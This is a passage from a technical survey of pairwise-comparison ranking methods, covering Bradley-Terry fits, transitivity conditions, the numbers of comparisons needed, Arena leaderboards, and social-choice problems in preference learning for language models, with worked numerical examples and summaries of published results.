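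The property is hard to prove because a change in one pair's results can alter the fitted quality of every other item. With three items, we can fix a's quality at zero. Another win for a over b then lowers b's fitted quality. The best-fitting quality for c, given those of a and b, rises and falls with b's, so both b and c fall relative to a. With four or more items, the extra win can reverse the order of two items other than a and b.

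In the running example, suppose B plays D another 100 times and wins every time. B's raw win rate rises from 0.753 to 0.815, which extends its misleading lead over A. In the fit, B gains on D, but A gains just as much and stays twice as strong as B. Noothigattu and colleagues show that when an item has only one opponent, the fitted gap between the two always matches their observed results exactly.

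### How an unbalanced fit can get an SST order wrong

The fit measured A correctly through its results against B because the model was true. If it is false, such indirect evidence can mislead. Consider four new items with this matrix:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | win-rate score | fitted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.698 | 1.25 |
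| Item 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.635 | 4.60 |
| Item 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.438 | 0.41 |
| Item 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.230 | 0 |

No entry is smaller than the one below it, so SST holds in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose the only comparisons are between items 1 and 3, items 3 and 4, and items 2 and 4. These pairs form a chain, so the fit matches all three win rates exactly. If item 4's quality is set to 0, item 3's quality is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, item 1's is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than item 3's, and item 2's is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60.

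The fit ranks item 2 far above item 1 and predicts that item 2 will win 97% of their comparisons, but it actually wins 40%. More data would only confirm the error, and no test of the model's fit could detect it. The error arises because the fit compares item 1 with item 4 through item 3, which beats item 4 only 60% of the time. This gives item 1 odds of 3.5 to 1 against item 4, when its true odds are 99 to 1. Item 2 has the same advantage over item 4, but the fit captures it in full because those two items were compared directly.

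Pareto efficiency doesn't help, because item 1 has no wins over item 4 to compare with item 2's. A few direct comparisons of items 1 and 2 don't help either. If the three original pairs are each compared 1,000 times, items 1 and 2 must be compared about 930 times before the fit puts item 1 ahead. Comparing all six pairs equally often guarantees the right order.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Elo ratings. Under SST with arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can give an inconsistent order even with unlimited games. In one of their simulations, the order was unreliable even among players whose ratings were confidently separated. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel also prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) that Elo scores fail to extract the transitive part of some elementary transitive games.

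Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that ratings depend on who plays whom when transitivity fails. With the four items, this happens even though transitivity holds. Chen and colleagues show that, when each pair is made of two independent draws, the fitted qualities are the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. When nearly all the draws come from two items, the fit must match their win probability almost exactly. Qualities that fit every distribution must therefore match the win probability of every pair, which makes the model true.

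Sampling is harder to control when a language model's own outputs supply the next round of comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that, under both IPO and DPO, repeated rounds can oscillate forever when preferences form a cycle. Under strong transitivity, IPO can instead give nearly all the probability to one response. Both problems arise when updates are large and most new responses come from the latest model. The researchers also give conditions that ensure convergence, including a limit on how strongly the latest model influences the next round.

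### Leaderboards of language models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes the ranking. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that some pairs of models appear more often than others in Arena's data. It therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of sampling its pair of models, a method that Arena's creators had recommended.

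The weights restore balance on average, so with enough data the fitted order is the win-rate order even if the model is false. They also add noise, because a few votes on a rare pair can receive large weights. Weighting cannot replace comparisons that never took place. In the four-item example, three pairs have no votes to weight, and the fit would still put item 2 first.

There is evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is false for Arena's votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes between similar models are more decisive than a single score per model allows, and it finds no sign that the sampling of newly launched models explains the effect. Singh and colleagues documented uneven sampling on Arena in 2025. The counterexample combines these two conditions, a false model and uneven sampling. This doesn't show that any particular model on Arena has the wrong rank, but it does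 mean that a large number of votes doesn't guarantee the right one.

Chance can distort a leaderboard even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that submit several copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the company benefits from the luckiest one. If three companies with equally good models submit one copy each, every company has a one-in-three chance of coming first. If one company submits two copies instead of one, its chance rises to one in two.

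The gains can be large because the margins on Arena are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place, and a typical pair of models had tens to hundreds of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of a model to Arena and found one ranked several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped.

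Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. If the fitted scores contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 2 scores higher, both receive copy 1's score. The company's best score is therefore always copy 1's, and the second copy no longer provides an extra chance at a high score. It can still slightly affect other models' fitted scores, since they face an additional opponent. The gain from submitting anything other than one copy of each model is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves this limit.

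## How many comparisons are needed, and what weaker assumptions cost

Ordering items and estimating their win probabilities can require very different numbers of comparisons. If A beats B 50.1% of the time, 1,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the probability to within about 3 percentage points, but showing that A is better takes about a million. If A almost always beats B, a handful of comparisons will show that A is better but won't give a precise estimate of the probability. The two tasks also require different assumptions. Counting wins recovers the win-rate order for any matrix of win probabilities, but estimates of the probabilities can improve on each pair's raw results only if the matrix has some structure.

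### Counting wins

Shah and Wainwright analyse a random schedule for n items. Every pair gets r chances to meet and takes each one with probability p, so it meets pr times on average. The analyst counts each item's wins and picks the k items with the most. The difficulty depends on the gap Δ between the win-rate scores of the items in places k and k + 1. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr))

then the analyst picks exactly the right k items, except with a probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. The theorem makes no assumption about the matrix. Under SST, these items are also the top k in the underlying order.

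Suppose we want the top 10 of 100 items, every pair meets exactly r times (so p = 1), and Δ is 0.05. The condition becomes r ≥ 64 log(100) / (100 × 0.05²), which is about 1,180 comparisons per pair, or 5.8 million in total.

Far fewer would do in practice, as a short calculation for p = 1 shows. A top-10 item should win at least nrΔ more comparisons than any outsider. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms can stray from its mean, and here it gives the outsider a chance of at most e^(−nrΔ²) of catching up. There are k(n − k) pairs of a top item and an outsider, so counting fails with probability at most

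k(n − k) e^(−nrΔ²).

In the example, 46 comparisons per pair bring this below 1%. The logarithm in the theorem comes from the number of such pairs, since even one outsider that ranks too high by chance makes the result wrong. The theorem requires more comparisons because it limits the chance of failure to a much smaller value and also covers p < 1, when some items are compared more often than others. Shah and Wainwright note that a constant of 4 instead of 8 still keeps the failure probability below 1/n². This cuts the requirement to about 295 comparisons per pair.

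By the second half of the theorem, if the constant is 1/7 or less, every method fails at least one time in seven on some matrix with the required gap. (This assumes at least seven items and a schedule dense enough that few items go without any comparison.) In the example, a constant of 1/7 corresponds to 0.38 comparisons per pair, or about 1,860 in total. The number guaranteed to be enough is 3,136 times the number proved to be too few, so the theorem is a poor guide to the size of a real experiment. But it does establish that halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed in the worst case, whatever the method. The second half of the theorem holds even among Bradley-Terry matrices, so an analyst who knew that the model was true could reduce the number of comparisons by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

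Shah and Wainwright call this method the Copeland method and describe it as a special case of the Borda count, while Zhang and Chen cite the same work and call the method Borda counting. Elsewhere, Copeland's method usually means counting the opponents that an item beats by majority, which gives the same count only when every pair is compared once.

Recovering the full order requires every gap between neighbouring scores to meet the condition. If the better of any two items wins 75% of the time, neighbouring scores among 100 items are 0.005 apart, and the theorem requires about 118,000 comparisons per pair. Allowing a few mistakes near the cut-off greatly reduces this number. If up to h of the k chosen items may be wrong, the condition applies instead to the gap between places k − h and k + h + 1. With h = 2, this gap is five times as wide in the example, so the number of comparisons required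 falls by a factor of 25.

In Shah and Wainwright's simulations with 500 items, counting wins found the top 125 every time under the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's model and three kinds of matrix that fit neither. One of the three was a Bradley-Terry matrix with one added item that always beat a quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data, did well under both models but often failed on the three other kinds of matrix, and it took at least 100,000 times as long as counting. These failures aren't evidence against the Bradley-Terry likelihood, because every pair met equally often and an exact maximum likelihood fit would therefore have ranked the items by their wins, as counting does.

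### When majorities need fewer comparisons

Counting is optimal, up to a constant, for the hardest matrices with a given gap, but on other matrices it can use more comparisons than necessary. In the earlier example of 100 items, where the better item always wins with probability 0.75, Hoeffding's inequality shows that counting recovers the full order with 99% probability from about 3,700 comparisons per pair. Taking the majority verdict in each pair requires only about 105. Counting needs more because neighbours in the order have the same chance of beating any other item, so their comparisons with other items only add noise to their win totals.

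Zhang and Chen's maximum score estimator uses direct results in this way, picking the order that best agrees with the observed comparisons. They extend weak transitivity to many raters by assuming that every rater is more likely to prefer the better item in every pair, though some raters may be much more reliable than others. Suppose that raters make m comparisons in total, spread roughly evenly over the pairs, and that q is the smallest difference between a rater's probabilities of choosing the better and the worse item. Then the share of pairs that the estimator puts in the wrong order is at most of order n log n / (mq²).

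Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so Zhang and Chen approximate it in two stages. They first give each item a number and replace the all-or-nothing count of agreements with a smooth logistic curve, which they sharpen in six steps. They then go through the list three adjacent items at a time, keeping any rearrangement that raises the count. The guarantee holds if the result agrees with the data at least as well as the true order does, even if it isn't the best order. In simulations, the result met this condition more than 95% of the time.

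The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the wrong order when 100 items had about two comparisons per pair:

| How often the higher item wins | Counting wins | Bradley-Terry fit | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on average in every pair | 8.9% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| 80% on average within each half of the ranking, 70% between halves | 12.5% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| As in a Bradley-Terry model | 7.1% | 3.8% | 6.5% |

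Zhang and Chen say the other methods do worse in the first two rows because SST fails and biases them. This is right for the second row, where the worst item in the upper half has a win-rate score of about 0.45 and the best item in the lower half about 0.55. The win-rate order would therefore have almost 3% of pairs wrong even with unlimited balanced data. But in the first row, averaging over raters gives a win probability of 0.75 in every pair, which satisfies SST. Counting and the Bradley-Terry fit would both reach the right order with enough balanced data, and they do worse here only because the scores are so close together. In the third row, where the size of a win rate is informative, the maximum score estimator makes 1.7 times as many errors as the Bradley-Terry fit. Counting does worst in all three rows, partly because items that happened to have more comparisons also collected more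 wins.

Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 male tennis players from professional matches between 2000 and 2018. Only 7% of the pairs ever met, and who met whom depended on the players' standing. Counting wins put David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray. The Bradley-Terry fit put Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, while the maximum score estimator swapped them. Zhang and Chen attribute Roddick's high place to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, whom both methods rank first. They argue that fifth place is more sensible for Hewitt because he had better records against Andre Agassi and Juan Martín del Potro. Roddick and Hewitt each beat the other seven times, so their direct record doesn't show which ranking is right.

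### Estimating the win probabilities

Now suppose that every pair meets once and the analyst wants the whole matrix. A common measure of error is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true entries. Shah and colleagues study the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for every matrix in a class:

| Assumption | Minimax error | Efficient method |
|---|---|---|
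| Difference model with a known, suitably smooth curve | order 1/n | maximum likelihood, order 1/n |
| SST | order 1/n, times at most log² n | singular value thresholding, order 1/√n |
| Moderate or weak transitivity | does not shrink as n grows | none can help |

The best error guarantee under SST is nearly the same as under a difference model, which is surprising because, for some SST matrices, every difference model has a constant error. Under SST, the entries of the sorted matrix change in only one direction along each row and column. Each entry is therefore constrained by the many entries around it, and combining them removes most of the noise.

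The error can't fall faster than 1/n because SST leaves some entries free. Suppose we know the order, and every item always beats those two or more places below it. The n − 1 win probabilities between neighbours can then take any values from 1/2 to 1 without violating SST. We see only one comparison for each, so the error in estimating it stays large however many items there are. Averaged over all n² entries, these roughly n errors give a mean error of order 1/n.

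Shah and colleagues obtain the SST guarantee by least squares, using the SST matrix closest to the observed wins and losses as their estimate. This is a routine computation when the order is known, but when it is unknown the method has to consider all n! orders. They knew of no efficient algorithm for this problem and suspected that none exists. An efficient method reaches the same rate if the better item in each pair wins with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin. It finds the order that contradicts the fewest results, then the closest matrix with that order. But its running time grows as such a high power of n that Shah and colleagues could not include it in their simulations.

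Singular value thresholding is fast and works on the full SST class. The analyst writes the results as a matrix, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 on the diagonal, and splits it into a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row. A pattern's singular value measures its size. With n items, random noise alone produces singular values up to about √n, while the largest true pattern has a singular value of at least n/2. For 100 items, these values are 10 and 50. The analyst subtracts 2.1√n from every singular value, drops any pattern whose value is now negative, and adds up the rest.

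Sourav Chatterjee showed that the error of a similar method falls at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4). Shah and colleagues improved this bound to 1/√n and proved that, for some SST matrices, no choice of threshold does better. The detail in an SST matrix can be spread over many small patterns, and thresholding removes these along with the noise. With 100 times as many items, the guaranteed error of thresholding falls by a factor of 10 and that of least squares by a factor of 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. The thresholded matrix may also violate SST or contain entries outside 0 to 1, which the analyst has to trim.

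Moderate transitivity gives no comparable help, because it lets too many probabilities vary independently. In a slight variant of Shah and colleagues' construction, 100 items in a known order are numbered from highest to lowest. The higher-ranked item wins with probability 0.51 in most pairs. But in the 1,275 pairs where the higher-ranked item has an odd number and the lower-ranked one an even number, that probability can be anything from 0.51 to 1.

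For any item j between items i and k, i beats j with probability 0.51 if j is odd, and j beats k with probability 0.51 if j is even. Moderate transitivity therefore never requires i to beat k with probability above 0.51, and the 1,275 free probabilities can take any values in their range. The result of one such pair gives no information about another. About a quarter of all pairs are free however large n is, so the mean error doesn't shrink as n grows. The same holds for weak transitivity, which allows even more matrices. An analyst who assumes only one of these conditions may still recover the order, for example with the maximum score estimator, but needs many comparisons of each pair to estimate its win probability.

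### Learning the curve from the data

Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley-Terry model departs less drastically from the Bradley-Terry model by keeping one quality per item but learning the link function. The first round fits the qualities with the logistic curve, then averages neighboring win rates that fall as the gap in quality grows. Suppose gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 have win rates of 0.55, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. The algorithm replaces the second and third rates with their average, 0.65, and joins the points with straight lines to get the new curve. It then holds this curve fixed while adjusting the qualities in small steps that never increase the error, and updates the curve afterward.

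The fit to the training data can't get worse from one round to the next, but too many rounds lead to overfitting. Yamasaki therefore chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held back from the fit. In simulations, a single update of the curve was usually best. In later rounds, unlike in the ordinary fit, the search for the best qualities can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The learned curve can also assign a probability of zero to an upset. If that upset occurs in new data, the likelihood is zero, so Yamasaki mainly uses squared error.

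Yamasaki tested the model on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis, hiding some of the pairs and predicting their results. With 90% of the pairs for fitting, the rank correlation with the hidden results rose from 0.410 to 0.424 in football, from 0.144 to 0.153 in baseball and from 0.189 to 0.193 in tennis. Yamasaki suggests these small gains come from declaring a tie when a pair is too close to call.

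The predicted probabilities improved mainly in tennis, or when very few pairs were available. In tennis, with half the pairs used for fitting, the mean squared error fell from 0.299 to 0.281. But always predicting an even match gives an error of at most 0.25, and neither model did better than this on average with any amount of training data. Only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs among the 457 players had met, so the ordinary fit was badly overconfident, and the learned curve partly corrected this. The result is so only weak evidence that the logistic curve has the wrong shape for tennis. A learned curve also can't fit an SST matrix like the one for the four cars.

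### Uneven schedules

The guarantees for counting and for SST matrices assume that pairs meet at random with equal probability. In practice, some items have many more comparisons than others. For the Bradley-Terry likelihood fit, Han and colleagues give an error bound that applies to very irregular schedules. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the error in the fitted gap between items i and j is at most

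√(R_ij log n) + (log n)² / λ

for every pair at once. The bound requires the true qualities to stay within a fixed range and λ to grow faster than (log n)².

R_ij is the effective resistance between the two items if we replace every comparison with a one-ohm resistor. Ten direct comparisons of A and B give a resistance of 1/10. An indirect route through C, with ten comparisons on each link, gives 2/10. With both routes, the resistance falls to 1/15. The second term depends on the whole network. The spectral gap, λ, is small when the comparison graph can be divided into two groups with few comparisons between them.

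In a well-connected graph where no pair meets more than once, the resistance R_ij is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of comparisons involving item i. The item with fewer comparisons therefore contributes more of the error. Under a further condition, Han and colleagues show that the error in a fitted gap is approximately normal. If most matches are nearly even, the variance of this error is about 4R_ij. For items with 100 and 400 comparisons, the standard error is then about 0.22, while odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a gap of 0.69.

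When pairs meet at random, Han and colleagues require only that n times the smallest probability that any pair meets grows faster than (log n)². The guarantee still holds if some pairs meet far more often than others. All of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true.

Under SST, a connected schedule may not be enough even with unlimited data. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove this for many common schedules in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose 100 items form two groups of 50, and the only comparisons are between the groups. If every item in the first group beats every item in the second with probability 0.75, a Bradley-Terry fit rates the items within each group as equally good. Under SST, they could be equal, or they could be ranked in any order, with the better of any two winning with probability 0.75. The probabilities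 for nearly half of all pairs therefore stay unknown, however many comparisons are made between the groups.

The remedy is to assign items to positions in the schedule at random. The two groups then almost certainly overlap in the ranking, so an item's win rate against the other group is a good guide to its rank among all 100. Pananjady and colleagues prove that random assignment makes consistent estimation possible for commonly used schedules. The schedule affects the error of their estimators only through the number of opponents each item meets.

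## When the comparisons come from people who disagree

Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. They pooled the answers, fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used the ranking to help set priorities in a kidney exchange algorithm. A patient's quality can represent how strong a single worker usually finds that patient's claim, but its meaning is less clear for a pool of workers with different views on age or health. Noothigattu and colleagues, who discuss this case, call it a "leap of faith" to assume that one model fits a whole group.

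The better of two items for a group could be the one that most people prefer, the one with the higher win rate in the pooled comparisons, or the one that gives people more utility on average. All three definitions agree when everyone ranks the items in the same order, but can disagree otherwise.

### One order, different degrees of confidence

Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C, but some people are more decisive than others. For half the people, neighbouring items differ in quality by 1, and for the other half by 3. Each person follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the pool is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

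| | A over B, and B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| People with gaps of 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| People with gaps of 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Pooled win probability | 0.842 | 0.939 |
| Bradley-Terry prediction from the pooled 0.842 | | 0.966 |

The pooled odds between neighbours are 5.3 to 1, so the product rule predicts odds of 28 to 1 for A over C. The actual odds are only 15 to 1, because the less decisive half picks C over A 12% of the time.

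The mixture satisfies SST, although it isn't a Bradley-Terry model. Whenever i is above j in the shared order, each person's win probabilities satisfy M_ik ≥ M_jk, and averaging over people preserves the inequality. Ranking items by win rate therefore still recovers the shared order.

This mixture also follows a difference model, whose link function is the average of the two groups' curves. But a mixture may not follow a difference model if people disagree about which gaps are large. Suppose half the people give four items qualities of 6, 5, 0 and 0, and the other half give them 3, 2, 2 and 0. In the pool, item 1 beats item 2 more often than item 3 beats item 4 (0.73 against 0.69), yet item 1 beats item 3 less often than item 2 beats item 4 (0.86 against 0.94). As with the four cars, no link function fits, but the win-rate order is still correct.

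Disagreement also shrinks the fitted gaps. In the first example, the average gap between neighbours is 2, but a balanced Bradley-Terry fit gives about 1.55. A person with a gap of 2 would choose the better neighbour 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the pool. When people's gaps don't vary too much, this shortfall in probability is roughly half the variance of the gap times the curvature of the logistic function. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) credits Shirali and colleagues with a related result for language model training, in which pooling introduces a variance term that depends on how much preferences vary. A small fitted gap can therefore mean that everyone finds two items similar, or that people differ in how similar they find them.

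### When the orders differ

Suppose that 51% of people rank the items A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes. A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, and B always beats C. We used this matrix earlier to show how win rates can disagree with majorities. A balanced fit puts B first, although a majority ranks A first. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but the true figure is 49%.

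The comparisons don't contain enough information to determine whether B is the wrong choice. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, B has an average utility of 1.49 and A only 1.02. But if A's supporters value A at 10 and the other values don't change, A's average rises to 5.1, even though the comparisons are the same.

The win-rate order is harder to defend when it depends on an item that nobody ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red, so blue wins. Then green becomes available. The three blue supporters rank it last, and the two red supporters rank it between red and blue. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red now has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins,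 although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Under SST, adding green could not have moved red ahead of blue.

Language models make this problem more likely because they can write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each extra copy of green would widen red's lead over blue. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the number of near-copies reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer.

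### Cycles from consistent people

The essay readers from earlier are split equally between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each reader has a clear order, but the group has none because its majority preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

Such cycles are uncommon among three items but become hard to avoid as the number of items grows. Three people who rank three items at random produce a cycle with probability 1/18. If they rank 300 items at random, we can divide the items into 100 separate triples, each with an independent 1/18 chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is above 99%. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that with three annotators the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

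*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the claim that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows, but adding annotators is not enough by itself. When many people rank three items at random, the chance levels off at about 9%. Random rankings also exaggerate the problem, since real people agree about many answers. In addition, a cycle among mediocre answers doesn't affect which answer is best.

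### The hidden-context theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering, the day of the week or how they interpreted the instructions. In their model, item a has utility u(a, z) in context z. Each comparison draws a context at random, and the item with the higher utility in that context wins. Thurstone's fluctuating impressions are a special case in which z is the noise.

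The theorem states that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items by their win-rate scores in the pooled matrix. It follows from the earlier result that balanced fits rank by win rate, because that result holds for any matrix, including one that averages over contexts. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the contexts have the same distribution for every pair. The last assumption fails if, say, doctors compare the medical answers and lawyers compare the legal ones. The fit must also be free to give each item any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a model whose scores are a linear function of the items' features can't, in general, reproduce the win-rate order.

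Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula for how this order differs from the order by average utility. An item's win-rate score is its average percentile across people, where its percentile for each person is the share of items that person likes less (counting ties as half). If an item goes from slightly better than its nearest rival to vastly better, its utility rises but its percentile stays the same.

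In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its users' preferences. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 50 units for the other 20%, a response that includes it raises average utility by 9.2 units but loses four comparisons out of five.

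A majority outvotes a minority with more at stake in this example, but the win-rate order can depart from average utility even when every majority favours the item with the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three items:

| | utility | average utility | win-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Item b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
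| Item c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Item a beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and b beats c with probability 0.9. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first because b beats c so reliably, even though b's usual advantage over c is only one unit.

No other way of analysing the comparisons can solve this problem in general. Suppose item a is worth 0 to everyone, and item b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. Then b is better on average but wins only half the time. If b is instead worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, it is worse on average but still wins half the time. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

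The fit does recover the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every item, and if even a small difference in average utility affects the win probability. The pool then follows a difference model. Having the same distribution for every item is plausible when the deviations are slips of attention, but not in the Pell Grants example, where users' deviations are much larger for one kind of answer than for another.

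Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context with comparisons that judged chatbot answers on either helpfulness or harmlessness. They had a language model relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for one trained on both standards. The researchers also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked the answers by the low end of that range. This penalises answers that do well on one standard and badly on the other, and it reduced the rate to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

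### Majority consistency and separability

Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form a complete order without cycles. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood violates this condition for every differentiable, strictly increasing link function whose logarithm is strictly concave. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts b's quality 0.32 above a's.

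This counterexample would hold even if all pairs were compared equally often, although Xiao and colleagues write that it relies on comparing some pairs more often than others. With the same win rates, b's win-rate score would be 0.603 and a's 0.567, so b would still come first.

To see how common such violations are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew the favourite's win probability in each of the three pairs uniformly at random between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley-Terry fit contradicted the majority order in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone's model in 17.8%. For balanced Bradley-Terry fits, the exact share, calculated from the win-rate scores, is 1/6. A third of the random matrices satisfy SST, which rules out a violation, so the fit contradicts the majority order in a quarter of the others. Real win probabilities are not uniformly random, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in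 practice.

Separability requires that if the fits to two datasets both rank a above c, the fit to the merged data does too. Noothigattu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a beats c by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In the first dataset, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. Each fit alone ranks a above c. The merged data contain nearly unanimous results for c over b and for b over a, and the fit predicts that c beats a 98% of the time, although a won 12 of their 20 comparisons.

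The Bradley-Terry model can fail this way only if at least one dataset is unbalanced. If both are balanced, each fit ranks the items by their wins. Merging the data adds those wins, so an item with more wins than another in both datasets also has more in total. Thurstone's model can fail even with balanced data. In simulations with three items, it violated separability for about 1.5% of pairs of balanced datasets. If two groups of people judge the same pairs equally often, an analyst can therefore pool their answers without risking this failure, but only by using the logistic curve.

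### One answer per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that the failure to follow majorities matters less in practice because developers usually collect only one answer for each pair of responses. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, and the fit ranks responses by how many others they beat. If the answers contain no cycle, the fit returns the order they imply.

This is true of the collected answers but not of the population they came from. In the example with the 51% majority, suppose a different random person judges each pair. The answers put A above both other items with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. They put B first 49% of the time and form a cycle the remaining 25%. Because the fit follows the collected answers, it puts the majority's favourite first in only about a quarter of cases.

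A developer who has several answers per pair can replace each pair's answers with the majority verdict before fitting. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit then ranks items by the number of opponents they beat by majority, which satisfies pairwise majority consistency. In the same example, this change in the ranking rule also changes the winner, because A beats both other items by majority and now comes first. Since A is undefeated, the fit needs a penalty on large qualities to stay finite. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take majority votes and discard the margins as noise.

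### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much pooling people's comparisons can reduce average utility. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every item and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β makes people more likely to choose the item with higher utility for them. At β = 5, a person with the largest possible difference in utility picks the better item 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half the best achievable average utility.

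If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many items. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. In it, β = 5 and about 20% of people have utility 1 for item a and 0 for everything else. The other 80% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for every other item. The minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons overall. All other pairs are even too. Item a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nobody could tell from the comparisons which item is a. This information is lost because the logistic curve flattens out, so the minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's but shifts the win probability only about four times as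 far from 1/2.

Choosing the item with the highest win rate has a worse guarantee. For large β, its distortion is at least about β and at most about β²/4. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It chooses a lottery over the items, rather than scoring each one, so that no other lottery beats it more than half the time. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the lottery gives each item a probability of 1/3. If one item beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that item. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend such lotteries for this reason.

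The lottery has a better worst case than the win-rate order, but it can still give a worse result in some cases. With the 51% majority, the lottery always picks A, while the win-rate order picks B. B has the higher average utility if the utilities of people's first, second and third choices are equally spaced.

The results for win rates look much worse when training can't move a language model far from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce answers with high fitted scores, usually subject to such a limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their construction, answers a and b rarely meet each other and mostly face a popular answer c. Most people slightly prefer a to b, but a tiny minority loves b and gives it a few extra wins against c, so b gets a higher score than a. This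 matters because the original model almost never writes c, and the limit prevents it from learning to. Training therefore shifts nearly all the probability to b, which has far lower average utility than a.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to write. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second considerably narrows the warning in the first. Disagreement between people always carries some risk of lost utility, but a catastrophic loss also requires this mismatch.

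### Compromise or overruled majority?

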